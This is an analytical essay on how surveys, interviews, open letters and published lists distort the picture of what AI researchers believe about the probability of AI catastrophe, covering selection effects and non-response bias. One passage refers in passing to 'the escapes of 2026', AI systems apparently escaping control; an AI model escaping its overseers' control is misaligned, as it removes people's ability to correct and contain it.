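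Field writes in his summary that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but his results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and the remaining 16% or so knew a little about it.

People who knew the term were slightly more concerned. The correlation between familiarity with it and agreement that the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Among people familiar with *scalable oversight*, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always just switch AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

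### Whether unfamiliarity lowers concern

Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. But worry could also lead people to read that literature, and a researcher who quickly decided that AI takeover was absurd would have little reason to learn safety vocabulary.

The few safety researchers in the sample could also account for much of the correlation. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, while academics averaged 3.27. If they also scored two points higher than everyone else on familiarity with instrumental convergence, and answers had a typical spread, the correlation would be roughly −0.15 to −0.2 even if familiarity was unrelated to agreement among the other 90% of the sample. A separate correlation for academics would be more informative.

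People can also know an idea without knowing its name. In the survey, 51% expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge in advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. That group must have included some of the 63% who did not know the term "instrumental convergence".

Field also ran a small experiment that tests the causal claim more directly. He randomly assigned respondents one of four short readings, including one by Russell on the difficulty of alignment and, for comparison, a news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the readings, and five minutes with an extract is a weak test of how a year of study might change opinions. Still, the result does not support the idea that skeptics would change their minds if somebody explained the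 argument.

Some skeptics had specific objections. One said that current methods do not lead to general AI at all. Another complained that a reading extended a trend line indefinitely, as if Moore's law could make transistors smaller than physics allows. The worried respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts, which should count against them if ignorance of alignment theory counts against the skeptics.

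### Pressures to sound certain

Skeptics have employers and investors too. One commenter on Mowshowitz's transcript guessed that LeCun wrote his posts with Meta's human resources department in mind. Another replied that if Meta had gagged him, he could have kept quiet, and that nobody was making him spend so much time arguing. That is a good answer to the suggestion that he was hiding a fear of AI, but a weaker one to the first commenter's next, narrower worry that an employee might avoid conceding a good point in public.

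LeCun's criticism of LLMs was awkward for Meta, which was building them, so it is good evidence of what he thought. His company, AMI Labs, has since raised over $1 billion, according to Brown University, while he argues that LLMs are a dead end. He held that view before he had the company, so the money isn't why he adopted it, but he now has a financial reason not to change his mind.

Skeptics may also have reasons specific to AI for understating the risk. A skeptic who thinks companies profit from stories of all-powerful AI may avoid saying "2%" because the number could become a headline. LeCun told Axios that some high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction. Someone who believes that might round a small probability down to zero out of kindness. AI researchers also have a history of promising human-level machines too early, and the field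 has lost funding and respect when those promises failed. Researchers may therefore be reluctant to admit a serious risk of takeover soon, since that would imply such machines may be close.

Public quarrels probably do the most to make researchers sound more certain than they are. Russell had told *Vanity Fair* that people had explained self-preservation to LeCun "in very simple terms", and LeCun complained that Russell was calling him stupid. After an exchange like that, it is hard to tell an opponent that he has a 2% chance of being right. But in the Hub interview, recorded the same month as his "preposterously ridiculous" remark, LeCun expected "a difficult, arduous engineering project" and allowed that people might abandon AI as unsafe, as they once abandoned nuclear-powered cars, though he was confident they would not need to. The interview is better evidence than the remark of how likely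 he thinks catastrophe is.

### Unworried people in worried workplaces

Saying that the risk is tiny is awkward in some circles. *P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the philosopher Will MacAskill as "optimistic" at 10 to 20%. According to the post, he notes that this is among the lowest estimates in serious circles. One reader objected that the range in the title left many people out.

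In a circle where colleagues challenge very low estimates, a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.5% would have to defend that number, while one who says 5% would not. A token 5 or 10% may therefore come from someone who privately thinks the danger is negligible, or who has no view. Granovetter's threshold model applies to these researchers too, since each may be waiting for others to say 0.5% first. Nobody has measured how many of them there are.

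Counting signatures on joint statements can overstate concern in a similar way, because people may sign a statement that goes further than their own worries. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023, then explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (Schneier, 2023) that his worry was more limited. He was concerned that AI and robots act directly on the physical world and that a single flaw can affect every copy of a system. He expected people to see new dangers coming long before they arrived, and added that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements".

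Asking for the steps behind an estimate can sometimes expose a token number. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5%. When asked for the steps, she gives a 20% chance that AI surpasses humans by then, a 10% chance that they lose control if it does, and a 25% chance that everyone dies if they lose control. Multiplying these gives 0.5%. She may have raised her overall estimate to fit in, or never done the multiplication. If she still says 5% after seeing the result, the interviewer can ask which of the three steps she would change.

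## Who gets heard in interviews, on social media and in lists of estimates

Most AI researchers have never said publicly how likely they think a catastrophe is. The minority who have may not be typical, so their statements may be a poor guide to what researchers in general believe. This kind of distortion, which arises when the people or statements observed are not typical of the whole, is called a *selection effect*. It can mislead a reader even if every speaker is honest and every reporter is accurate.

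Several choices determine whose estimates readers see. People choose whether to enter the field, and then whether to speak publicly. Journalists and podcast hosts choose whom to interview, platforms promote some posts over others, and list-makers choose which estimates to copy.

### Who enters the field

People choose jobs partly based on what they already believe. Someone who expects AI to surpass humans soon and fears the result has a strong reason to work on AI safety, while someone who expects it in 200 years will probably do something else. Safety researchers would therefore be more worried than other computer scientists even if the arguments for worry were poor.

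Frontier labs attract people with particular beliefs too. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Participants at labs said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join a frontier lab. Most of the lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to AI that does AI research, while the academics more often saw major obstacles.

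Lab staff's views may also have been shaped by what they have seen at work. One former lab researcher in the study attributed the difference to having seen first-hand how fast AI improved and how earlier objections turned out to be false. Lab staff's opinions deserve extra weight if they are more worried because they know more, but not if they are more worried because calm people never applied. A lab could find out which explanation is right by asking new employees for an estimate in their first week and again two years later.

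Some of the most worried people also resign from labs, as Kokotajlo and Coxon did, so selection into the field does not always bias estimates in the same direction.

### Who chooses to speak

Speaking up is riskier in some workplaces than in others. A doctoral student told Field and colleagues that academics who bring up an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly designs better and better AI, risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Lab participants said their leaders encourage such conversations at work, though talking to colleagues is very different from talking to reporters.

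Suppose there are 1,000 researchers who would all answer honestly if they spoke, and the most worried are by far the most likely to speak.

| Private estimate | Researchers | Share who speak publicly | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 700 | 2% | 14 |
| 10% | 250 | 8% | 20 |
| 60% | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 6.4% | 64 |

The 64 speakers give an average estimate of about 32% and a median of 10%, compared with an average of 6.9% and a median of 2% for all 1,000 researchers. Very worried people make up 5% of the researchers but 47% of the speakers. The speakers' median is five times too high, which is about as far off as their average, even though statisticians often prefer the median because a few extreme answers can't move it much.

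The distortion can also make researchers seem less worried to the public than they are. If 8% of the first two groups spoke, but fear of ridicule kept all but one of the 50 very worried researchers quiet, the average estimate among the 77 speakers would be 4.8%.

### Correcting for the people who stay silent

If we knew how likely each group of researchers was to speak, we could correct the distortion by counting each speaker as one divided by their group's speaking rate. In the group that estimates 2%, one in 50 researchers speaks, so each speaker counts as 50 researchers. Each speaker counts as 12.5 researchers in the 10% group and about 1.7 in the 60% group. The 14, 20 and 30 speakers then represent 700, 250 and 50 researchers, and the average returns to 6.9%.

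If speaker *i* gives the estimate xᵢ and had a probability rᵢ of speaking, the corrected average is the sum of xᵢ/rᵢ over all speakers divided by the sum of 1/rᵢ. The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the idea behind this correction in 1952, and survey researchers routinely use it when they know the probabilities because they designed the sample themselves.

Nobody designed the sample of people who talk about AI catastrophe. To work out that 2% of calm researchers speak, we would need to know that there are 700 of them, which is what we are trying to find out. The same 64 speakers could come from a very different population. If every researcher had the same 6.4% chance of speaking, about 219 researchers would hold an estimate of 2%, 312 would hold 10% and 469 would hold 60%, and the true average would be 32%. We cannot tell from the speakers' statements alone which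 population they came from.

Guessing the rates helps only if the guesses are accurate. Someone who guessed that 4% of the calm group spoke, rather than 2%, would get an average of 9.5%, while someone who guessed 1% would get 4.9%. If nobody in a group speaks, weighting can't correct for its absence because there are no estimates from that group to weight.

Researchers with different private estimates may not be equally likely to state them in public. A survey could measure this by privately asking a random sample of AI researchers for their estimates, then checking which of them had given one publicly. The results would make later public statements easier to interpret, provided the people who agreed to take part were not unusual.

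### Whom hosts invite and what platforms amplify

Some speakers appear far more often than others. If the 30 very worried speakers in the example each gave five interviews, and the other 34 gave one each, the average estimate across the 184 interviews would be 50%. A producer who always paired a very worried guest with a calm one would represent groups of 50 and 700 people equally, and leave out the 250 in between.

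Fame strongly affects who gets invited. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Hundreds of researchers and people in industry had already signed it. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) pointed out in *Why They're Worried* that the public heard the opinions of only a few signers, such as Musk and the institute's president, Max Tegmark. In September 2026, Axios explained Hubinger's estimate to its readers and compared it with figures from Hinton, Musk and Amodei.

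Hosts also decide who gets asked for a number at all. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, got a p(doom) of 12% from Buterin, 85% from each of the AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Duvenaud, and 5% from the live streamer Destiny, so he does not only interview people who agree with him. But all four were willing to discuss the subject at length, which many researchers are not.

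On social media, a few people produce most of what everyone else reads. Ten percent of users write over 90% of political content online, according to the University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026). Readers tend not to allow for this. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, asked Americans what share of active Reddit accounts had posted a severely toxic comment over an 18-month period. The average guess across three surveys was about 41%, but the true figure was 3%. Those accounts had written a third of everything on the site, toxic or not, and people guessed that share fairly accurately, at about 40%.

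The 3% depends on a strict definition, which required software to predict that nine in ten people would find a comment severely toxic. If the threshold is five in ten, 33% of accounts qualify and the public's guess is only a little too high. The study is about insults on Reddit, so its percentages can't be applied to AI researchers. But counting posts as if they were people seems an easy mistake to make on any subject. Someone who saw 20 alarming posts about AI in September 2026 may have been reading four or five authors.

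*What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media* (Iyer, 2025) describes work by Lisa Oswald and colleagues, who compare outspoken users to the tip of an iceberg. They warn that scholars who infer public opinion from posts may misjudge what the silent majority thinks and how much its members differ.

Researchers can get a skewed picture of their colleagues' views even if they never go online. The economist Matthew Jackson's *The Friendship Paradox and Systematic Biases in Perceptions and Social Norms* (2016) analyzes why this happens. Popular people have more interactions, so they have more influence on what everyone else thinks is normal. If one very worried researcher in a department of 20 knows everybody, and each of the others knows only three people, including her, she makes up a twentieth of the department but a third of the people each colleague hears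 from. A well-connected skeptic would distort the picture just as much in the other direction.

### Published lists of p(doom)

A reader who looks up p(doom) will probably find a list such as PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, which names 22 people, from Yampolskiy at the top to LeCun near the bottom, and gives no rule for who belongs on it. The list includes PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, as well as the election forecaster Nate Silver, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission. None of the 22 works in China. Participants in Field and colleagues' interviews who know the Chinese research community said that skepticism about an intelligence explosion is widespread there.

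PauseAI's list mixes individuals' estimates with four group averages and some grim comparisons, such as Russian roulette and a year of weekly BASE jumps. Meindertsma and a large survey of machine learning researchers each get one line, so an average of the lines would be meaningless. PauseAI acknowledges that people define doom differently and often give no time frame, and it includes low estimates. But it also has a reason to want the list to look alarming, because the page ends by asking readers to join its campaign.

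If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book, has a narrower selection. Everyone it quotes had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so LeCun could not appear. The page can't show how common worry is, but it usefully prints each person's words and the year. The words reveal how different the estimates are:

- Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind said "like 20 percent or something" in 2023. The interviewer had asked for the probability that she personally would die from AI before 2100.
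- Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" in 2011. He was talking about the year after AI reaches roughly human level, and he doubted that anybody had a good estimate.
- Leike's 10 to 90% came from his interviewer, who described his own view that way. Leike replied that he would probably give the same range.
- Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, gave 50% in 2024 over "an undefined time period".
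- Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave more than 80% in 2023 and said his figure had been about 20% two years earlier.

A list that prints only names and percentages would lose nearly all of this. Dates are especially easy to lose. One online table dates Legg's estimate to May 2025, when it was already 14 years old. Hendrycks's answer quadrupled in two years, so readers cannot assume that a person still holds an undated estimate.

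If a reader consulted only one source, their idea of what Hinton believes would depend on which one they chose. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes only the higher of his two numbers, and Axios gives only the lower. PauseAI notes that he has called a good outcome "Kinda 50-50" and that he earlier mentioned 10%.

Soares and Yudkowsky dislike the practice of summarizing someone's views as a single p(doom). They argue that a person who thinks the world can't prevent a catastrophe could give the same number as one who thinks the world could prevent it but won't. They also complain that people in Silicon Valley trade these numbers like baseball cards.

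Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* partly addresses the first complaint. It groups people by whether they think outside controls on AI can work, warns against comparing the numbers directly, and marks anyone who leads or co-founded a company building frontier AI as having a conflict of interest. This is a clear improvement, but campaigners and authors have professional stakes too. The list also relies on published interviews, surveys and posts, so its contents still depend on who chose to speak and whom interviewers chose. A quotation that appears in several lists is still only one piece of evidence.

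### Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey

A survey can reach people who would never volunteer an estimate in public. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at organizations including MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He asked how likely it was that the value of the future would fall drastically short of what it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The 44 people who replied gave median answers of 20% and 30%, and mean answers of about 30% and 40%.

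These figures are outdated, since they predate ChatGPT, but it is still useful to compare them with earlier public estimates. Someone who kept a database of published estimates ranked the survey's results about fourth highest of roughly 15. That was surprising, because most of the earlier estimates came from people at the same organizations, so an average of 44 answers should have landed near the middle.

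One explanation is that safety researchers gave lower numbers in public to avoid sounding alarmist. A participant in the discussion of the results said he had twice caught himself giving lower probabilities than usual that transformative AI would arrive soon, when talking to people who might be put off by high ones. But earlier surveys also produced lower figures than Bensinger's, even though they were anonymous, which should have removed that pressure.

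The wording and the sample explain at least part of the gap. Many earlier estimates covered only the next century or only extinction, while Bensinger set no deadline and counted any drastic loss of the future's value. Five of the 27 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, and their answers to the second question averaged 80%. The average for all respondents falls from 40% to 28% without MIRI staff and those who named no employer. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed an overlapping group at about the same time and got a median of 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. Only one of the 43 respondents who gave them an affiliation worked at MIRI.

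So the comparison is only weak evidence that safety researchers were understating their worry in public, and better evidence of how much a small survey's results depend on which organizations it reaches. PauseAI's list describes the result as the average of 44 AI safety researchers and doesn't mention the question they answered.

Bensinger had also predicted in 2017, before his survey, that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations would give a probability above 10% in answer to something close to its first question. Of the 19 respondents from those organizations who described themselves as safety or strategy researchers, 11 (58%) did. Opinion may have shifted after he made the prediction, but even a well-connected insider had expected more researchers to share his worries than he found.

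### The safety leaders of 2026 and the 25 interviews

A more recent survey covers people who lead the field. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only event for people who work on the largest risks to humanity, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to have their answers published gave a median of 25% and an average of 34%. Half the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and they ranged from 5% to 95%.

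The summit's organizers warned that the sample was self-selected and probably leaned toward people who had already decided that these risks deserve full-time attention. One critic said that the invitations favored people with a particular set of views and that the reading list promoted some of those views before attendees voted. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading anything. Nobody gave an answer below 5%. A researcher who puts the chance at 0.5% would have had little reason to attend a summit on existential security, so the absence of such answers doesn't show how common that view is elsewhere.

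The survey is good evidence that the people who run safety organizations are seriously worried, though to widely varying degrees. It isn't evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Its average of 34% is between Bensinger's two averages, but this doesn't show that worry has held steady since 2021, because the people, the event and the deadline all differ.

Field and colleagues interviewed a wider mix of people, but on a different question. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The team found seven of the 25 through a literature search, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts or recommendations from earlier participants. Participants could recommend people who disagreed with them, which helps widen the range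 of views, but they could only recommend people they had heard of.

Twenty of the 25 participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The planned questions cover what risks people see and how much these worry them compared with other AI risks, but not the probability of catastrophe, so the result does not show that 80% of leading researchers fear catastrophe. Someone could rank automated research first among AI risks and still think all of them are small. Many participants ranked it highly because it would speed up every other danger, and others worried about the concentration of power or the loss of their own jobs.

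Even in a random sample of 25 people, 20 agreeing would be consistent with agreement among anywhere from about 60% to 93% of the whole group. The interviews are much more useful for understanding people's reasons. Participants spoke anonymously for 40 minutes or more and could explain why they expected labs to keep their best models private, or why they distrusted fixed legal limits. They also candidly described the pressures on speech in academia and industry, which a list of percentages cannot show.

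### Why a signature is not a probability

Open letters can provide large samples. The 2023 pause letter gathered over 50,000 signatures in under two months. But a signature shows only that someone was willing to endorse a text, and people do that for many reasons.

Struckman and Kupiec, then students at MIT, asked early signers of the open letter calling for a pause in AI development why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope that a pause would happen, and the students reported that a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenarios in parts of the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Another signer, Ricardo Baeza-Yates, thought the letter's request and its reasons were both wrong, and an anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

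Most of the signers interviewed did not fear extinction, so a newspaper would have been wrong to count them all as people who did. They signed because they wanted AI development to slow down and thought the letter would get attention. Some hoped to give companies an excuse for caution. Others wanted regulators to act on misinformation, job losses or the power of a few firms.

The students acknowledged a strong sampling bias. They heard only from signers who answered an email, so their interviews can't show whether signers were more worried than researchers who refused to sign. The interviews do show that some prominent signers had no great fear of extinction, so a signature alone isn't evidence enough to conclude that someone has a high p(doom). The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" three years later differed in much the same way.

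Whether someone signs also depends on how much risk they will accept. James Koppel, one of the interviewees, was extremely worried about extinction, but he argued that even a 1% chance of it would be reason enough not to build such AI. By that standard, a person who puts the risk at 1% should sign. Yudkowsky, whose estimate is among the highest, declined to sign the pause letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. A reader who judged worry by signatures would therefore consider a signer at 1% more worried than Yudkowsky.

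Organizers could fix much of this with little effort by adding an optional, confidential question next to the space for a name. It would ask for the signer's probability of one defined event by one date, and the organizers could publish the spread of answers with the letter.

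## What large surveys of AI researchers show, and who did not answer

ESPAI asks researchers who have published AI papers for probabilities and reports their answers without names. In every round, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to human extinction or a similarly bad outcome. But about 85% of the people invited in 2023 did not answer, so the results may not represent the whole group if those people hold different views.

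### How ESPAI chooses and questions people

Grace's team writes to every author it can find from a set of leading publication venues. It does not pick experts itself or let people pass the survey around. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 20,066 emails sent, 18,459 of them to working addresses, and 2,778 responses, or 15% of the working addresses.

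The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team also announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and offered $50. It did all of this to bring in people with no particular interest in AI catastrophe.

Each respondent saw only some of the questions, chosen at random. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It had three versions, and no respondent saw more than one.

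| Version in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

About 95% of all respondents answered at least one version of the question. Some critics saw that only about a quarter had answered the 100-year version and wrongly concluded that most people had skipped the subject. Nearly everyone also answered a separate question about how good or bad the long-run effects of human-level AI would be. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was also 5% on that question.

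The loss-of-control version has the highest median, although it describes the narrowest event. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so one person could not sensibly give both answers. But different people answered the two versions, and the means differ by only about three percentage points. Most people choose round numbers such as 5 or 10, so a small shift in opinion can double the median.

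### Results from 2016 to 2024

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. Newspapers usually shortened the results to "researchers think there is a 5% chance", which hides how much the respondents disagreed. Half gave 5% or less, while a minority gave estimates high enough to raise the mean above 16%.

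About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those people still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. So roughly a third of all respondents expected things to go well and also saw a risk most people would call serious.

These answers date from October 2023. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and released the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts calls the 2024 survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, although its 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.

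The 2024 result that Alexander cites, with over half of respondents giving at least 10%, could be a large change from 2023 or almost none, because the wording he quotes appears in all three versions of the question. If his figure comes from the loss-of-control version, it matches the 2023 median of 10% for that version. If it comes from the basic version, the median has at least doubled.

Alexander reports that, on a different question, 72% of the 2024 respondents wanted AI safety research to have higher priority, compared with 70% in 2023, 69% in 2022 and 49% in 2016. Most of the increase came before ChatGPT, and the share has changed little since. Alexander thinks estimates of the danger would probably be higher now than in 2024, which is plausible after the escapes of 2026, but the 2024 survey is the latest.

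### How far the people who did not answer could change the result

*Non-response bias* is the error that arises when people who answer a survey hold different opinions from those who don't. Suppose 15% of invited researchers answer and half of them give extinction at least a 10% chance, which is close to the real figures. The share of all invited researchers who hold that view could then be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the 85% who didn't answer share it, to 92.5%, if all of them do.

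The economist Charles Manski has long argued that researchers should start from worst-case bounds like these, because they require no guess about the people who did not answer. A bigger survey with the same response rate would not narrow the bounds. With 2,778 respondents, the error from chance alone is about two percentage points either way. A million respondents would make that error negligible, but if they were only 15% of those invited, the true share could still be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%.

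In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* mailed about ten million ballots, got more than two million back and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt, who then won about 61% of the vote. The political scientist Peverill Squire concluded in 1988 that the mailing list was skewed, but that the magazine would still have picked the right winner if everyone on the list had replied.

Neither extreme is at all likely for ESPAI. A more useful approach is to ask how much more willing worried researchers were to answer. If a share *s* of respondents are worried, and worried people were *k* times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share is *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)). With half of respondents worried and an overall response of 15%, this gives:

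| Worried people's likelihood of answering, compared with others | Worried people who answered | Others who answered | True share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 11% | 22.5% | 67% |
| Equally likely | 15% | 15% | 50% |
| Twice as likely | 22.5% | 11% | 33% |
| Five times as likely | 45% | 9% | 17% |
| Ten times as likely | 82.5% | 8% | 9% |

Worried authors could easily have been twice as likely to respond as their colleagues. That would mean a third of the authors invited, or about 6,000 people, gave extinction at least a 10% chance. A fivefold difference is much harder to believe when the invitation doesn't mention risk. Nearly half of the worried authors would have had to complete a survey that fewer than one in ten of their colleagues completed.

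A survey of people drawn to the subject can produce very different numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of ESPAI's basic question to the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40 to 60% band, about ten times ESPAI's median. The people who chose to attend were probably more worried than most, but they also came from a different population and answered a slightly different question more than two years later. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap came from self-selection.

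On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) doubted the value of any survey with a 15% response rate. The commenter suspected that unconcerned researchers had been less likely to open it, and suggested inviting fewer people and paying them more. A rough calculation supports that suggestion. Suppose AI Impacts invited 400 authors at random and 320 answered. The error from chance would rise to between five and six points, but if half the respondents were worried, the true share among those invited would have to be between 40% and 60%, whatever the other 80 thought. Paying each respondent $300 would cost $96,000, about the total AI Impacts says it paid its respondents.

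### Objections from researchers who were invited

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected the main criticisms in early 2024, several of them from people invited to take the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected that some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task.

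His refusal is a case of non-response connected with opinion. He also compared the questions with those of previous years, so at least some invitees can evidently tell what the survey is about despite a vague invitation. His complaint about the assumption is fair for the question on long-run effects, which asks people to suppose that human-level AI will exist. But the three extinction questions ask only about "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems", and their medians were no lower.

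Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He said it encouraged "baseless speculation" about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that such talk distracted from more urgent problems. Grace concedes in AI Impacts' October 2025 FAQ that it is unclear how much of people's probability is for literal extinction rather than permanent disempowerment or other terrible outcomes. She sees some evidence that the extinction share is low. A headline saying that researchers see a 5% chance of AI "wiping out humanity" therefore overstates the result, because the question was not only about extinction.

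Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the survey invitation because she doesn't answer strangers who email her asking for more work. She guessed that the survey attracts junior people who get less email, and she criticized it for leaving out conferences on AI ethics. Her reason for not answering had nothing to do with how likely she thinks extinction is, but the results could still be biased if senior researchers respond less often and, as a group, see more or less danger than junior ones.

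Other critics objected that AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risk seriously. Grace replies that this kind of work is easy to fund, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money is paid to respondents to reduce non-response bias. Funders could more easily have influenced which questions the survey asks than how thousands of researchers answer them.

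### Which worries Grace's defense answers

The FAQ makes a strong case that any unworried people who quit partway through did not skew the median. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the last page. Grace considers a worst case in which everyone who left or skipped the extinction question was among the least concerned. The true median would then be the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is also 5%.

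Grace estimates that about 15% of the people who open the survey and look at the first pages leave without answering anything. In 2023 that would be roughly 490 people. If all of them thought extinction practically impossible, counting them would lower the share who are worried from, say, 50% to about 43%.

She also has good evidence that the 5% median did not come from AI safety enthusiasts. Respondents reported how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The median was still 5% among those who answered "very little" or "a little", who had talked about the subject a few times at most. People who have thought so little about a subject are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey to promote it. Only 10.3% of respondents called it a particular interest. If half of all respondents gave extinction at least a 10% chance, and that half included everyone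 with a particular interest, removing the interested group would lower the share only to 44%.

This test removes the enthusiasts but does not account for skeptics who never responded. A researcher who thought hard about AI takeover, decided it was nonsense and deleted the survey invitation is missing from both the full sample and the group that had hardly thought about the subject.

Grace's evidence about such people is thin. In 2024 her team gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined. Out of tens of thousands, twelve used it, and two of those said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from the research, such as support for slowing AI. From this she suggests that perhaps 10% of non-respondents declined because of their opinions, though she thinks even that is unlikely. If 10% is right, all of them would answer 0%, and the other non-respondents resemble the people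 who replied, then a 50% share of worried researchers would fall to about 46%, and the median estimate would still be 5%. But the group of skeptics who did not answer could be much larger, since only twelve people chose to explain why they declined.

Her team also compared respondents with non-respondents on traits it could look up. Women were about a third less likely to answer than the average researcher, and those who did answer expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Women were only about a tenth of those invited, so even if their average estimate differed from men's by ten points, their lower response rate would have moved the overall average by only about a third of a point. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to answer, but they gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so correcting for their lower response rate would slightly raise the overall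 estimate.

The combined evidence makes it hard to believe that the median estimate among authors in 2023 was really close to zero. The share giving at least 10% is less certain, and could plausibly have been a third rather than nearly half. People who have barely considered the subject may answer 5% and mean little more than "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", and one experiment that asked for odds in the form "1 in X" got far lower estimates.

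Grace suggests testing directly for non-response bias by offering some people much more than $50. Suppose 15% of authors respond for the usual payment, and half of those who respond are worried. Suppose also that 45% of a second random sample respond when offered $500, and 40% of those who respond are worried. About 35% of the people who responded only because of the larger payment would then be worried. This would show that non-response bias exists but did not produce the main result.

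### The University College London survey

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) ran a survey that seems to contradict ESPAI. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, wanted to know whether a public debate "dominated by a few powerful voices" reflected what researchers think. More than 4,000 researchers from over 90 countries answered. Asked what worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk. Responsible AI UK's article about the results, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, says "Our survey suggests not".

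The share of researchers who name extinction as their biggest worry doesn't show how likely they think it is. Suppose all of the respondents gave AI a 5% chance of causing extinction and thought it nearly certain to flood politics with false information. If asked what worried them most, they might all name false information, and the share naming extinction would be zero. Someone who gave extinction only a 1% chance might still name it first, because so much is at stake.

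ESPAI's respondents show the same pattern. Grace and colleagues reported that 86% of respondents to the 2023 survey said AI making it easy to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. In the same survey, the median estimate for extinction was 5%.

The general mood in the two surveys is also similar. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of the UCL respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two about equal, and 9% saw more risks. ESPAI found that most researchers were optimistic on balance, despite an estimated 5% chance of catastrophe.

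The UCL result is good evidence that most AI researchers don't think of extinction first when somebody mentions the dangers of AI. ESPAI can't show this because its questions bring up extinction, and some respondents may have had no estimate until they were asked for one.

The UCL survey is also more exposed to non-response bias. According to Grace, only 4% of the people invited answered, the organizers chose whom to invite by a process that outsiders can't check, and they excluded about 20% of completed surveys. Grace runs the competing survey, but these points can be checked. With a 4% response rate, the share of all invited researchers who would have named existential risk could in principle be anywhere from 0.1% to 96%. A low response rate does not prove that a survey is wrong, and when Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva reviewed 59 studies in 2008, they found that the rate alone was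 a poor guide to the size of the bias. The bias depends on whether people's reasons for not answering are related to the question, which is harder to judge when the organizers have done little to find out.

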